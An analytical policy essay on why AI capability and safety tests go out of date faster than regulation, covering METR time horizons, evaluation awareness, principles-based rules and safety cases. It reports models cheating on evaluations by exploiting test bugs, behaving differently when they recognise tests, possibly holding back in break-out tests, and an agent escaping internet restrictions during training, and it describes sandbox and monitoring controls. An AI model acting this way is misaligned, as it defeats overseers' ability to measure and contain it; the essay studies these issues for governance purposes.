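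In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Cheating meant exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. The model's evaluation result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
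| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the suite's reliable range |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, based on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI abilities.

A regulator whose rule named this measure would have had to choose one row of the results. If the rule set a threshold of eight hours, the figure METR's template used in its example of a cyberattack tier, the standard result of 11.3 hours would be above it. But the interval begins at five hours, so the model might be on either side. Someone would also have to defend counting cheating as failure, since an attacker might value that skill.

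A rule that required a new assessment at every tenfold increase in time horizon would also treat easy and hard advances alike. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

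METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

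That leaves room for future models to improve, but it takes more work. Even though software could score the older tasks automatically, an evaluation took METR at least one to two weeks. People have to judge whether a new evaluation design is useful, and an auditor can't quickly repeat their judgement.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

Tests of hacking ability seem to be going out of date in a similar way. In July, just before a 1 August deadline for new American testing standards, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that frontier models were outpacing the benchmarks for these skills.

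The levels companies assign to models can also stop distinguishing between them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, treats all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest, as "High" in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. A test that showed only whether a model had reached that level therefore no longer distinguished between OpenAI's current models. By November, OpenAI had placed both GPT-6.2 models at the next level, "Critical", in cybersecurity, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi.

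In biology, developers have been adding new kinds of test. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of three:

- Bio-Probe uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that it will support a hypothesis.
- EUREKA-Bench asks the model to develop new methods of computational biology, and scores accuracy and novelty separately.
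- A test by the firm Sequitur Research measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone, using harmless organisms.

SWE-bench Verified went wrong because models learned its answers in training. That can't have happened with Bio-Probe, because nobody has published its results. But it has only 21 of them. If each were one right-or-wrong question and a model got 70% right, the standard error would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 21), or 10 percentage points, so the test would miss most differences between successive models. Once the academics publish, the next model may also train on their papers, which would make the test out of date.

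OpenAI calls Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench exploratory and still reports its earlier biology tests. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of those earlier tests. OpenAI is therefore adding new tests while keeping the old ones, as happened with the diesel tests.

The American government has also begun to commission its own tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, which Scale AI developed with NIST's centre for AI standards. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 models on it. They generally scored about 50%, and the best scored about 67%, so the benchmark isn't saturated yet. Scale keeps the questions secret because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. This should keep the benchmark useful for longer, but it also prevents outsiders from checking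 for faulty questions like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro.

Scores on one of Anthropic's tests are still far from the maximum. The test gives expert teams 16 hours to work on a biology task with the model, and graders then judge their reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi complains that Anthropic never said what result would have crossed its next threshold. A test like this may stay informative for years, but it leaves the developer to decide afterwards how to interpret the scores.

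### When the model recognises the test

Some tests become less reliable because models learn to tell them apart from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

Signs of evaluation awareness are common in 2026. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, released about two months earlier. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi reports that Google's model showed much more evaluation awareness than earlier Gemini models, and finds mixed evidence on whether it changed the results.

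The possible effect on the evidence is easy to work out. Let *r* be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it doesn't notice a test, and *q* the share of test cases in which it does notice. In the worst case, the model behaves perfectly whenever it notices, and the measured rate of misbehaviour is

*m* = (1 − *q*) × *r*

If *q* is 2%, the test captures 98% of the true rate, and the shortfall hardly matters. At 20.6% it captures 79%, and at 90% it captures 10%. More test cases would reduce the statistical error but not this bias.

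A tester who knew *q* could correct for it, but the usual evidence is what the model writes while reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The worst case may also be far from what actually happens, since a model can recognise a test and behave no differently, or behave worse because nothing seems to be at stake. The measured rate could therefore be too low or too high by an unknown amount.

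When a model can detect that it is being tested, the results are least reliable for tests of how it tends to behave, including much red-teaming. Tests of knowledge should be affected less. A chemistry question has the same right answer whether or not the model detects the test, so its score falls only if it underperforms on purpose. This problem is harder for a regulator to deal with than a saturated benchmark, because replacing one test with another of the same type doesn't solve it.

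### Lifespans and legislation

The table compares these lifespans with the time that rules have taken.

| Test or rule | Time |
|---|---|
| METR's enlarged suite, to the warning about measurements above 16 hours | 3 months |
| SWE-bench Pro, from OpenAI's recommendation to its retraction | 5 months |
| SWE-bench Verified, from publication to OpenAI's withdrawal | 18 months |
| California's SB 53, from introduction to signature | About 9 months |
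| EU Code, longest gap between assessments of a developer's safety framework | 12 months |
| California's SB 813, from the March 2025 version to signature | About 18 months |
| EU AI Act, from entry into force to the amendment of Article 56 | Almost 2 years |

A test named in a bill could be outdated before the bill becomes law. Suppose the drafters of SB 813 had named SWE-bench Verified in March 2025, when the benchmark was seven months old and widely used. OpenAI withdrew it in February 2026. The company advised using SWE-bench Pro instead, but retracted that advice in July. Either test would have been outdated when the Governor signed the bill in September.

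More generally, suppose officials revise a rule every *T* months and each time name a test that stays useful for another *L* months. If *L* is shorter than *T*, the rule names a stale test for a share of the time equal to

(*T* − *L*) / *T*

With a revision every two years, a test that lasts 18 months would be out of date 25% of the time, and one that lasts five months would be out of date 79% of the time. Annual revision would remove the problem for the first test but leave the second out of date 58% of the time. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that officials notice a failing test at the next revision and have a better one ready. However, OpenAI notes that AI agents now make faulty tests much easier to find, so people should notice them sooner.

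The EU Code requires developers to assess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months. An American state can't easily change its laws that often, but under SB 53 a developer can update its tests that often because it chooses them in its own framework. Companies that set their thresholds by benchmark scores, as xAI does, therefore run less risk of being stuck with an old test than they would if a statute specified it. They also have more opportunity to drop a test that gives an unwelcome result.

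### Naming a type of test

A rule can name a specific test, such as SWE-bench Pro, or a type of test, such as benchmarks, red-teaming or uplift studies. The EU Code mostly names types, and only as examples. This should last longer than naming specific tests, because a developer can replace one benchmark with another and still satisfy the rule.

SWE-bench Pro replaced SWE-bench Verified, but both coding benchmarks took their problems and tests from existing code projects, and many of the tests in both required details that the instructions left out. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks from scratch. A rule would have gone out of date within three years if it had named "benchmarks from public code projects" instead of just "coding benchmarks".

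Uplift studies depend less on secret questions, because participants have to do something in the physical world. But the models can change while a study is running, as happened in the trial by Hong and colleagues. The comparison group will also get harder to define, because as AI spreads through search engines and ordinary software, people who work without it will look less like the people the study is supposed to represent.

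The question may also change from how much a model helps a person to how much of the work it can do alone, as in the Sequitur test. If models come to do most of a laboratory procedure themselves, even a well-run study of beginners could measure something that no longer matters much.

Pre-release testing as a whole may be going out of date for some purposes. METR argues that as training continues, developers need to make sure that models aren't just learning to evade monitoring. It says a traditional pre-release evaluation can't establish this, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

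METR has tried an assessment with that kind of access. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. That is nearly three times the 20 business days that the EU Code gives as an example length for an evaluation. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders can't judge how convincing it is. thezvi adds that the estimate concerned an internal model, not Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released within days of the report. Evaluators with this access can answer questions that a benchmark can't, but their work is slow and few people can check it.

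Rules that specify only types of evaluation also make results somewhat less comparable. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, found that labs often test different things, and that when they report the same benchmark they may use different versions, tools or settings. Even a single organization's version of a benchmark can change. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, and it substantially changed the software around the benchmark in February 2026. A regulator that wanted comparable scores would also have to specify the version and settings, which go out of date soonest.

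### Whether a stale test does harm

An outdated test may simply be useless. If every new model scores 98% on a test of dangerous knowledge, the test can't distinguish between them, but nobody would read the score as proof of safety. Developers then usually treat the models as dangerous and add safeguards, which may be unnecessary but err on the side of caution.

Tests can also overstate what AI can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam argues that extrapolations from METR's time horizons greatly overestimate the length of research tasks that AI can complete in practice. He relies on data from OpenAI and Google about their own use of AI, on work that is messier than benchmark tasks. If he is right, a rule with a time-horizon threshold in hours would have applied to some models too early.

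Tests give false assurance when they make a model look weaker or better behaved than it is. Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified lowered models' scores, and the error could have affected safety decisions because OpenAI tracks coding progress as part of its safety framework. Models that recognise they are being tested could likewise appear better behaved than they are. METR might also have given false assurance about GPT-5.6 Sol if it had published its standard reading of 11.3 hours without the other two figures.

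A sound test can also give a result that stops being true. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes a benchmark of 542 biology prompts that checks whether models refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones. SecureBio ran it repeatedly on models from ten developers between 6 October and 5 November 2026. Most results stayed flat, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. That probably made the model more useful. But if its refusals of dangerous requests had changed as much, the results the company published at launch would have misled officials, because they don't cover changes after release.

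The EU Code's exemption for "similarly safe" models could give false assurance when benchmarks are saturated. If the older model already scores 98% on the light-weight benchmarks, the new one can hardly score higher, even if it is much more dangerous, so it would automatically meet the exemption's benchmark condition.

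## Two proposals for controlling the drift: rules tightened in stages, and safety cases

When a rule names a specific test, officials have to keep replacing that test, and they will often be late. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that they wait before naming one. Governments would begin with broad principles and close supervision of the few companies that build the most advanced models, then make the requirements more specific as knowledge improves. Duties would still move from outcomes towards methods, but officials would choose which ones and when.

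### Principles first

In this scheme, a principle is close to an outcome duty, and a rule is close to a method rule. Schuett and colleagues treat principles and rules as two ends of a spectrum. They place each requirement on it separately, by asking how specific the requirement can usefully be and who knows enough to write it.

They applied these questions to nine safety practices from a British government paper. Reporting duties could already be quite specific, because it is fairly clear what governments need to know and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. Security requirements should be moderately specific, since national security experts know a lot about theft and sabotage but less about attacks unique to AI.

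Rules on model evaluations belong near the abstract end, because evaluation is still "more art than science". The most abstract version would only require companies to test their systems by adequate methods. A slightly more detailed one could mention evaluations and red-teaming, list the kinds of capability to test, involve independent third parties and require that results inform release decisions. The paper advises against a detailed testing regime at any level, including in voluntary standards and NIST's guidance, mainly because the best way to elicit a model's abilities differs between models and the developer's own staff usually know it best.

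The advice on voluntary standards matters because the drift in Europe has come mostly through non-binding documents. The EU Code is close to the fuller version, though its benchmark condition for "similarly safe" models is already more specific.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that American nuclear regulation went in the opposite direction. In-house experts first wrote concrete rules, and regulators later moved towards principles. They also concede that starting with rules may be better where adequate safety measures already exist, where people outside the companies can improve them equally well, or where legal certainty matters most.

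### Seven assumptions, two years later

The proposal depends on seven assumptions. The table compares them with what has happened since.

| Assumption in 2024 | Events of 2025 and 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change fast | OpenAI found failures that its pre-release evaluations had missed | Supported |
| Many safety practices are new | OpenAI retracted its advice on a coding benchmark after five months, but company frameworks already overlap on security and accountability | Supported for evaluations, weaker elsewhere |
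| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Developers rebuilt their own containment, while outsiders supplied some of the newest biology tests | Partly supported |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | OpenAI described its pause in training as a competitive cost | Supported |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | The EU AI Office gained powers to demand documents and test models | Weakened on information, less so on expertise |
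| Regulators can assess practices better than they can write detailed rules | The AI Office has only begun to enforce | Untested |
| Developers can handle legal uncertainty | The largest can afford it, but Meta cited it when refusing to sign the EU Code | Mixed |

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the episode that most clearly supports the first assumption. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, OpenAI saw failures that its existing evaluations hadn't caught. It paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. A rule that listed the old evaluations would have missed the same failures. The episode also supports the assumption about innovation, because only OpenAI could see what had gone wrong.

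The assumption about incentives is harder to use. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused training without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. If caution costs a company money, one could conclude either that companies can't be trusted with broad principles or that they would find their way around detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues admit it is unclear which conclusion is right.

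The plan depends mostly on the claim that regulators can assess a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. This is plausible, since readers can often spot a flaw in an argument they couldn't have written. But officials, like auditors, would tend to compare each evaluation with other developers' submissions. Supervision under broad principles would then produce unwritten rules, which is the drift the plan was supposed to control.

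The largest developers can also withstand uncertainty, but they still dislike it. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked for mandatory national regulation based on capabilities. This isn't necessarily a request for detailed rules, but somebody would have to measure the capabilities.

### What happened to principles in British finance

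Britain's Financial Services Authority tried something similar in the 2000s, when it moved towards regulating banks and other financial firms by principles. Julia Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, describes a constant dispute in which firms wanted more specific guidance and the regulator thought they should work things out for themselves. Black notes that regulators with detailed rules face the same dispute. But principles leave firms with more to work out.

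She identifies seven paradoxes, which concern interpretation, communication, compliance, enforcement, internal management, ethics and trust. Several of them describe drift.

In the paradox of interpretation, a general principle acquires a precise meaning that the rulebook doesn't contain. The rules of AIM, London's junior stock market, didn't specify what proportion of a company's shares had to be available to the public on admission, but the exchange had a rule of thumb of at least 10%. People in that market knew about it, while a newcomer reading the rules would not have.

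In the compliance paradox, principles let firms choose their own methods, but firms choose cautious, similar ones for fear that the regulator might not accept their choices. The FSA required firms to treat customers fairly and let them design their own systems. A fairly small group of consultants then sold similar systems to many of them. Black cites anecdotal evidence of an "arms race" for the latest and most expensive compliance models, but says nobody had yet studied in detail how firms applied the initiative. Her account fits the auditors and evaluators that frontier developers hire, who are also few and have several clients each.

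The FSA explained its expectations in a stream of speeches and policy documents, which made firms more anxious as compliance officers read each one for hints of a change. The AI Office's private dialogues and taskforce meetings could have a similar effect, though outsiders can't see what is said in them.

A regulator would still want principles so that it can punish conduct its specific rules don't cover. In 2005 the FSA fined Citigroup £4 million and took back almost £10 million of profit after its traders had sold €12.9 billion of government bonds within seconds, disrupted several markets and bought some of the bonds back at lower prices. The traders had broken no specific rule, because nobody had foreseen the strategy, so the FSA relied on two general principles. An AI regulator will probably need the same freedom, because many of the 2026 incidents surprised the companies themselves.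 But Black argues that highly punitive enforcement turns principles into detailed rules, because firms seek detail to protect themselves, while enforcement that is too soft makes the principles less credible. She thinks the solution depends on trust between regulator and firm, some of which must exist before the principles can work.

Black (2010), in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation*, writes that principles-based regulation then took "a severe battering" in the financial crisis, although detailed rules did not fare much better. The crisis therefore doesn't show that the FSA should have written more rules, but it does suggest that a government shouldn't expect broad principles to work without a regulator that is able and willing to challenge firms.

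### Deciding when to tighten

Black's evidence suggests that the stage of broad principles would be shorter than planned, because firms would ask for detail from the first day and consultants would supply it if officials didn't. A staged plan helps with this only if officials also write down which expectations are not yet rules.

Schuett and colleagues would tighten requirements as best practices emerge and regulators build capacity, but officials need something more definite to act on. One possible condition is that a test should enter a rule only if it is likely to stay useful for longer than the rule takes to revise. With yearly revision, SWE-bench Verified would have qualified and SWE-bench Pro would not. Officials can't know a test's lifespan in advance, but they can make a rough estimate from how long its predecessors lasted. Under this condition, reporting formats and some security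 controls could become rules soon, while named benchmarks for dangerous abilities might have to wait for years.

The plan could also fail by never reaching its later stages. Developers that had grown used to broad principles would have reason to argue that the science wasn't ready, and they would hold most of the evidence about whether it was.

### How a safety case works

Another proposal is to require developers to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and let them choose the tests. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms. Schuett and colleagues suggest that developers might submit one before releasing a new frontier model, so the two proposals can work together.

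Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four kinds of argument that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe:

- It is completely unable to cause one.
- Control measures around it are strong enough to prevent one.
- It could cause one, but its developer has good grounds to trust it not to.
- Credible AI advisers, more capable than the people in charge, judge it to be safe.

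Suppose a developer wants to continue training a model that writes and runs its own code. Part of the safety case might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model will not reach the live internet during this training run |
| Argument | It can act only inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. A network boundary blocks every connection out of the sandbox. If the boundary fails, a monitor pauses the run |
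| Evidence | A list of every service the model can reach, the results of strong models trying to break out, and timed tests of the pause |
| What would defeat it | A connection missing from the list, a model that holds back during the break-out test, or a monitor that misses the attempt |

The first of these defeats has already happened in a training run. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

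A safety case can also expose an assumption that is not visible in test scores. Suppose a developer has four layers of protection, and each fails to stop 5% of escape attempts. If the layers fail independently, about 6 attempts in a million get through all four (0.05^4). But if 1 attempt in 100 exploits a weakness that all four share, such as a faulty list of permitted connections, at least 1 in 100 gets through, which is 1,600 times as many. The four test results are the same in both situations. The writer of a safety case has to state that the layers fail independently, and a reviewer can then question that assumption.

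### OpenAI's version

OpenAI, which had just paused training of its most capable models, endorsed the idea on 28 September 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, a goal OpenAI called an "aspirational north star", acknowledging that it would be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

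The guidelines don't cover a model's use after training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Within training, however, they are specific. Developers should:

- review training data by hand as well as with AI agents
- track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block the run
- prevent automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to disguise it
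- let partly trained models attack the sandboxes, in order to find gaps
- store records of what agents did where nobody can alter them
- monitor agents live, with alerts that can pause a run

The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, adds that several senior managers should review each safety case, that any of them should be able to veto the run, and that managers' performance reviews should take the safety case into account.

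By 18 November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. It names two bodies, its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A veto by a manager with a stake in the product has some value, but it is not an outsider's judgement.

Someone must also decide when a safety case is due. On 1 December, InfoCom reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wanted companies to prove that their safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to pass a set capability limit. They preferred to base the limits on perplexity combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain as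 if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations.

Perplexity is a flawed proxy for capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could use such techniques to make a model considerably more capable without crossing a limit based on perplexity alone. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. Rules that don't prescribe any test within the safety case may still depend on a specific test to decide when a safety case is required.

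### Whether templates bring the drift back

OpenAI's guidelines show how quickly a flexible format such as a safety case acquires expected contents. The company set out to describe an argument but published a list of practices, which it plans to codify. If a regulator adopted the list, a developer that stored its records differently would have to explain why, much as developers now do when they depart from an example in the EU Code.

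Researchers have also published safety case templates. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) covers the argument that a model can't help enough with cyberattacks to pose an unacceptable risk. The developer describes how harm could occur, chooses proxy tasks that stand in for the steps involved, designs evaluations around those tasks and reports the results. Schuett co-wrote both this paper and the staged proposal. The template doesn't prescribe the proxy tasks, but once a few developers had filled it in, their tasks would be the obvious ones for the next developer to copy.

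Still, a template for an argument constrains developers less than a list of tests does. A developer that copies the tasks also has to explain how they represent the harm. That explanation would no longer hold for a saturated benchmark, so an official can reject the benchmark without waiting for a new rule. Drift would tend to happen instead in the kind of argument that officials expect.

That can go out of date too. Arguments from inability are the easiest to support with familiar evaluations, but OpenAI already treats its current models as highly capable in cybersecurity and biology, so it can hardly argue inability in those areas. It would have to rely on control measures or on the model's trustworthiness. Evidence of trustworthiness is weaker when models can tell they are being tested, and officials used to a template for inability arguments would have little experience in judging that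 evidence.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare existing safety cases for AI alignment with established practice in safety assurance, find that they fall short, and work through a case study of their own. This implies that AI researchers could improve their safety cases by learning more from older industries, although those industries have a mixed record themselves.

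### A safety case that became paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Only a few years earlier, BAE Systems had drawn up the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, published his findings in October 2009.

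Haddon-Cave concluded that the safety case should have caught the danger that leaking fuel could reach very hot pipes. The people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, and they treated the work as a paperwork exercise. BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading BAE's reports.

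The whole system was in place for the Nimrod, including a contractor, a customer and an independent checker, and the documents were long. Engineers could also inspect the aircraft's pipes, while a team arguing that an AI model is trustworthy has no equivalent part to inspect. A company that has already spent heavily on a training run will also want the case to conclude that the model is trustworthy.

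The best defence of safety cases comes from the same review. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep them, but he wanted them to be shorter, easier to understand and written by the people who operate the system. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that their authors would look for danger instead of trying to prove there was none. Ordinary airworthiness checks had also missed the design flaws for decades, so a fixed list of checks had done no better. Because the safety case listed its hazards one by one, the review could identify the unfinished work, as it could not have done from a passed benchmark.

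The defence is convincing, but much of it applies after an accident. To prevent the accident, someone with authority needed to read the hazard log before the aircraft flew and ask why so many entries were unresolved.

### Officials who can read the argument

Both proposals therefore depend on officials with enough time, access and technical judgement. A regulator needs little expertise to enforce a fixed benchmark, but to reject a safety case it needs someone who can identify a hazard the case omits and defend that finding against the company's researchers.

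The staged proposal demands the most from regulators at the beginning, when expertise is scarcest. Officials have to supervise without detailed rules while learning enough to write some. That burden should fall as the requirements become more detailed. Schuett and colleagues want regulators to build capacity urgently, with investigative powers and perhaps officials permanently based in developers' offices. They also want regulators eventually to be able to judge safety cases without outside help.

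The regulator's workload grows with the number of safety cases filed. Suppose four specialists need 20 working days to review each one, or 80 person-days. If eight developers each file six a year, the 48 safety cases take 3,840 person-days, or about 19 full-time reviewers working 200 days a year. If each developer instead had to file one whenever it continued a frontier training run, as OpenAI proposes, and that came to 50 a year, the regulator would need about 160 reviewers. These numbers are invented, but when the European Commission launched the AI Office in 2024, it planned just over 140 staff for all of the Office's work, including research and helping businesses adopt AI. The Office's Scientific Panel adds only part-time help.

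Nuclear power gives some idea of how many staff a fuller system needs. In recent years the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has employed close to 3,000 people to oversee fewer than 100 power reactors, along with other nuclear sites and materials, and it bases resident inspectors at the power plants. Reactors change far more slowly than AI models.

A regulator with too few reviewers would have to ration their time. It could reserve full reviews for the largest changes in capability, but it would again need a proxy to identify them. It could ask for a standard template so that reviewers could find the same information in the same place, or let outside evaluators read the safety cases first. These measures are reasonable, but each brings back some of the drift toward prescribed methods.

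Companies may define what a good safety case looks like before regulators have the staff to do so. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body for frontier AI safety by early 2027, according to thezvi, who welcomes the plan. If officials couldn't judge safety cases themselves, they would probably adopt that body's standard for a good one, which the developers under review would have helped to write.
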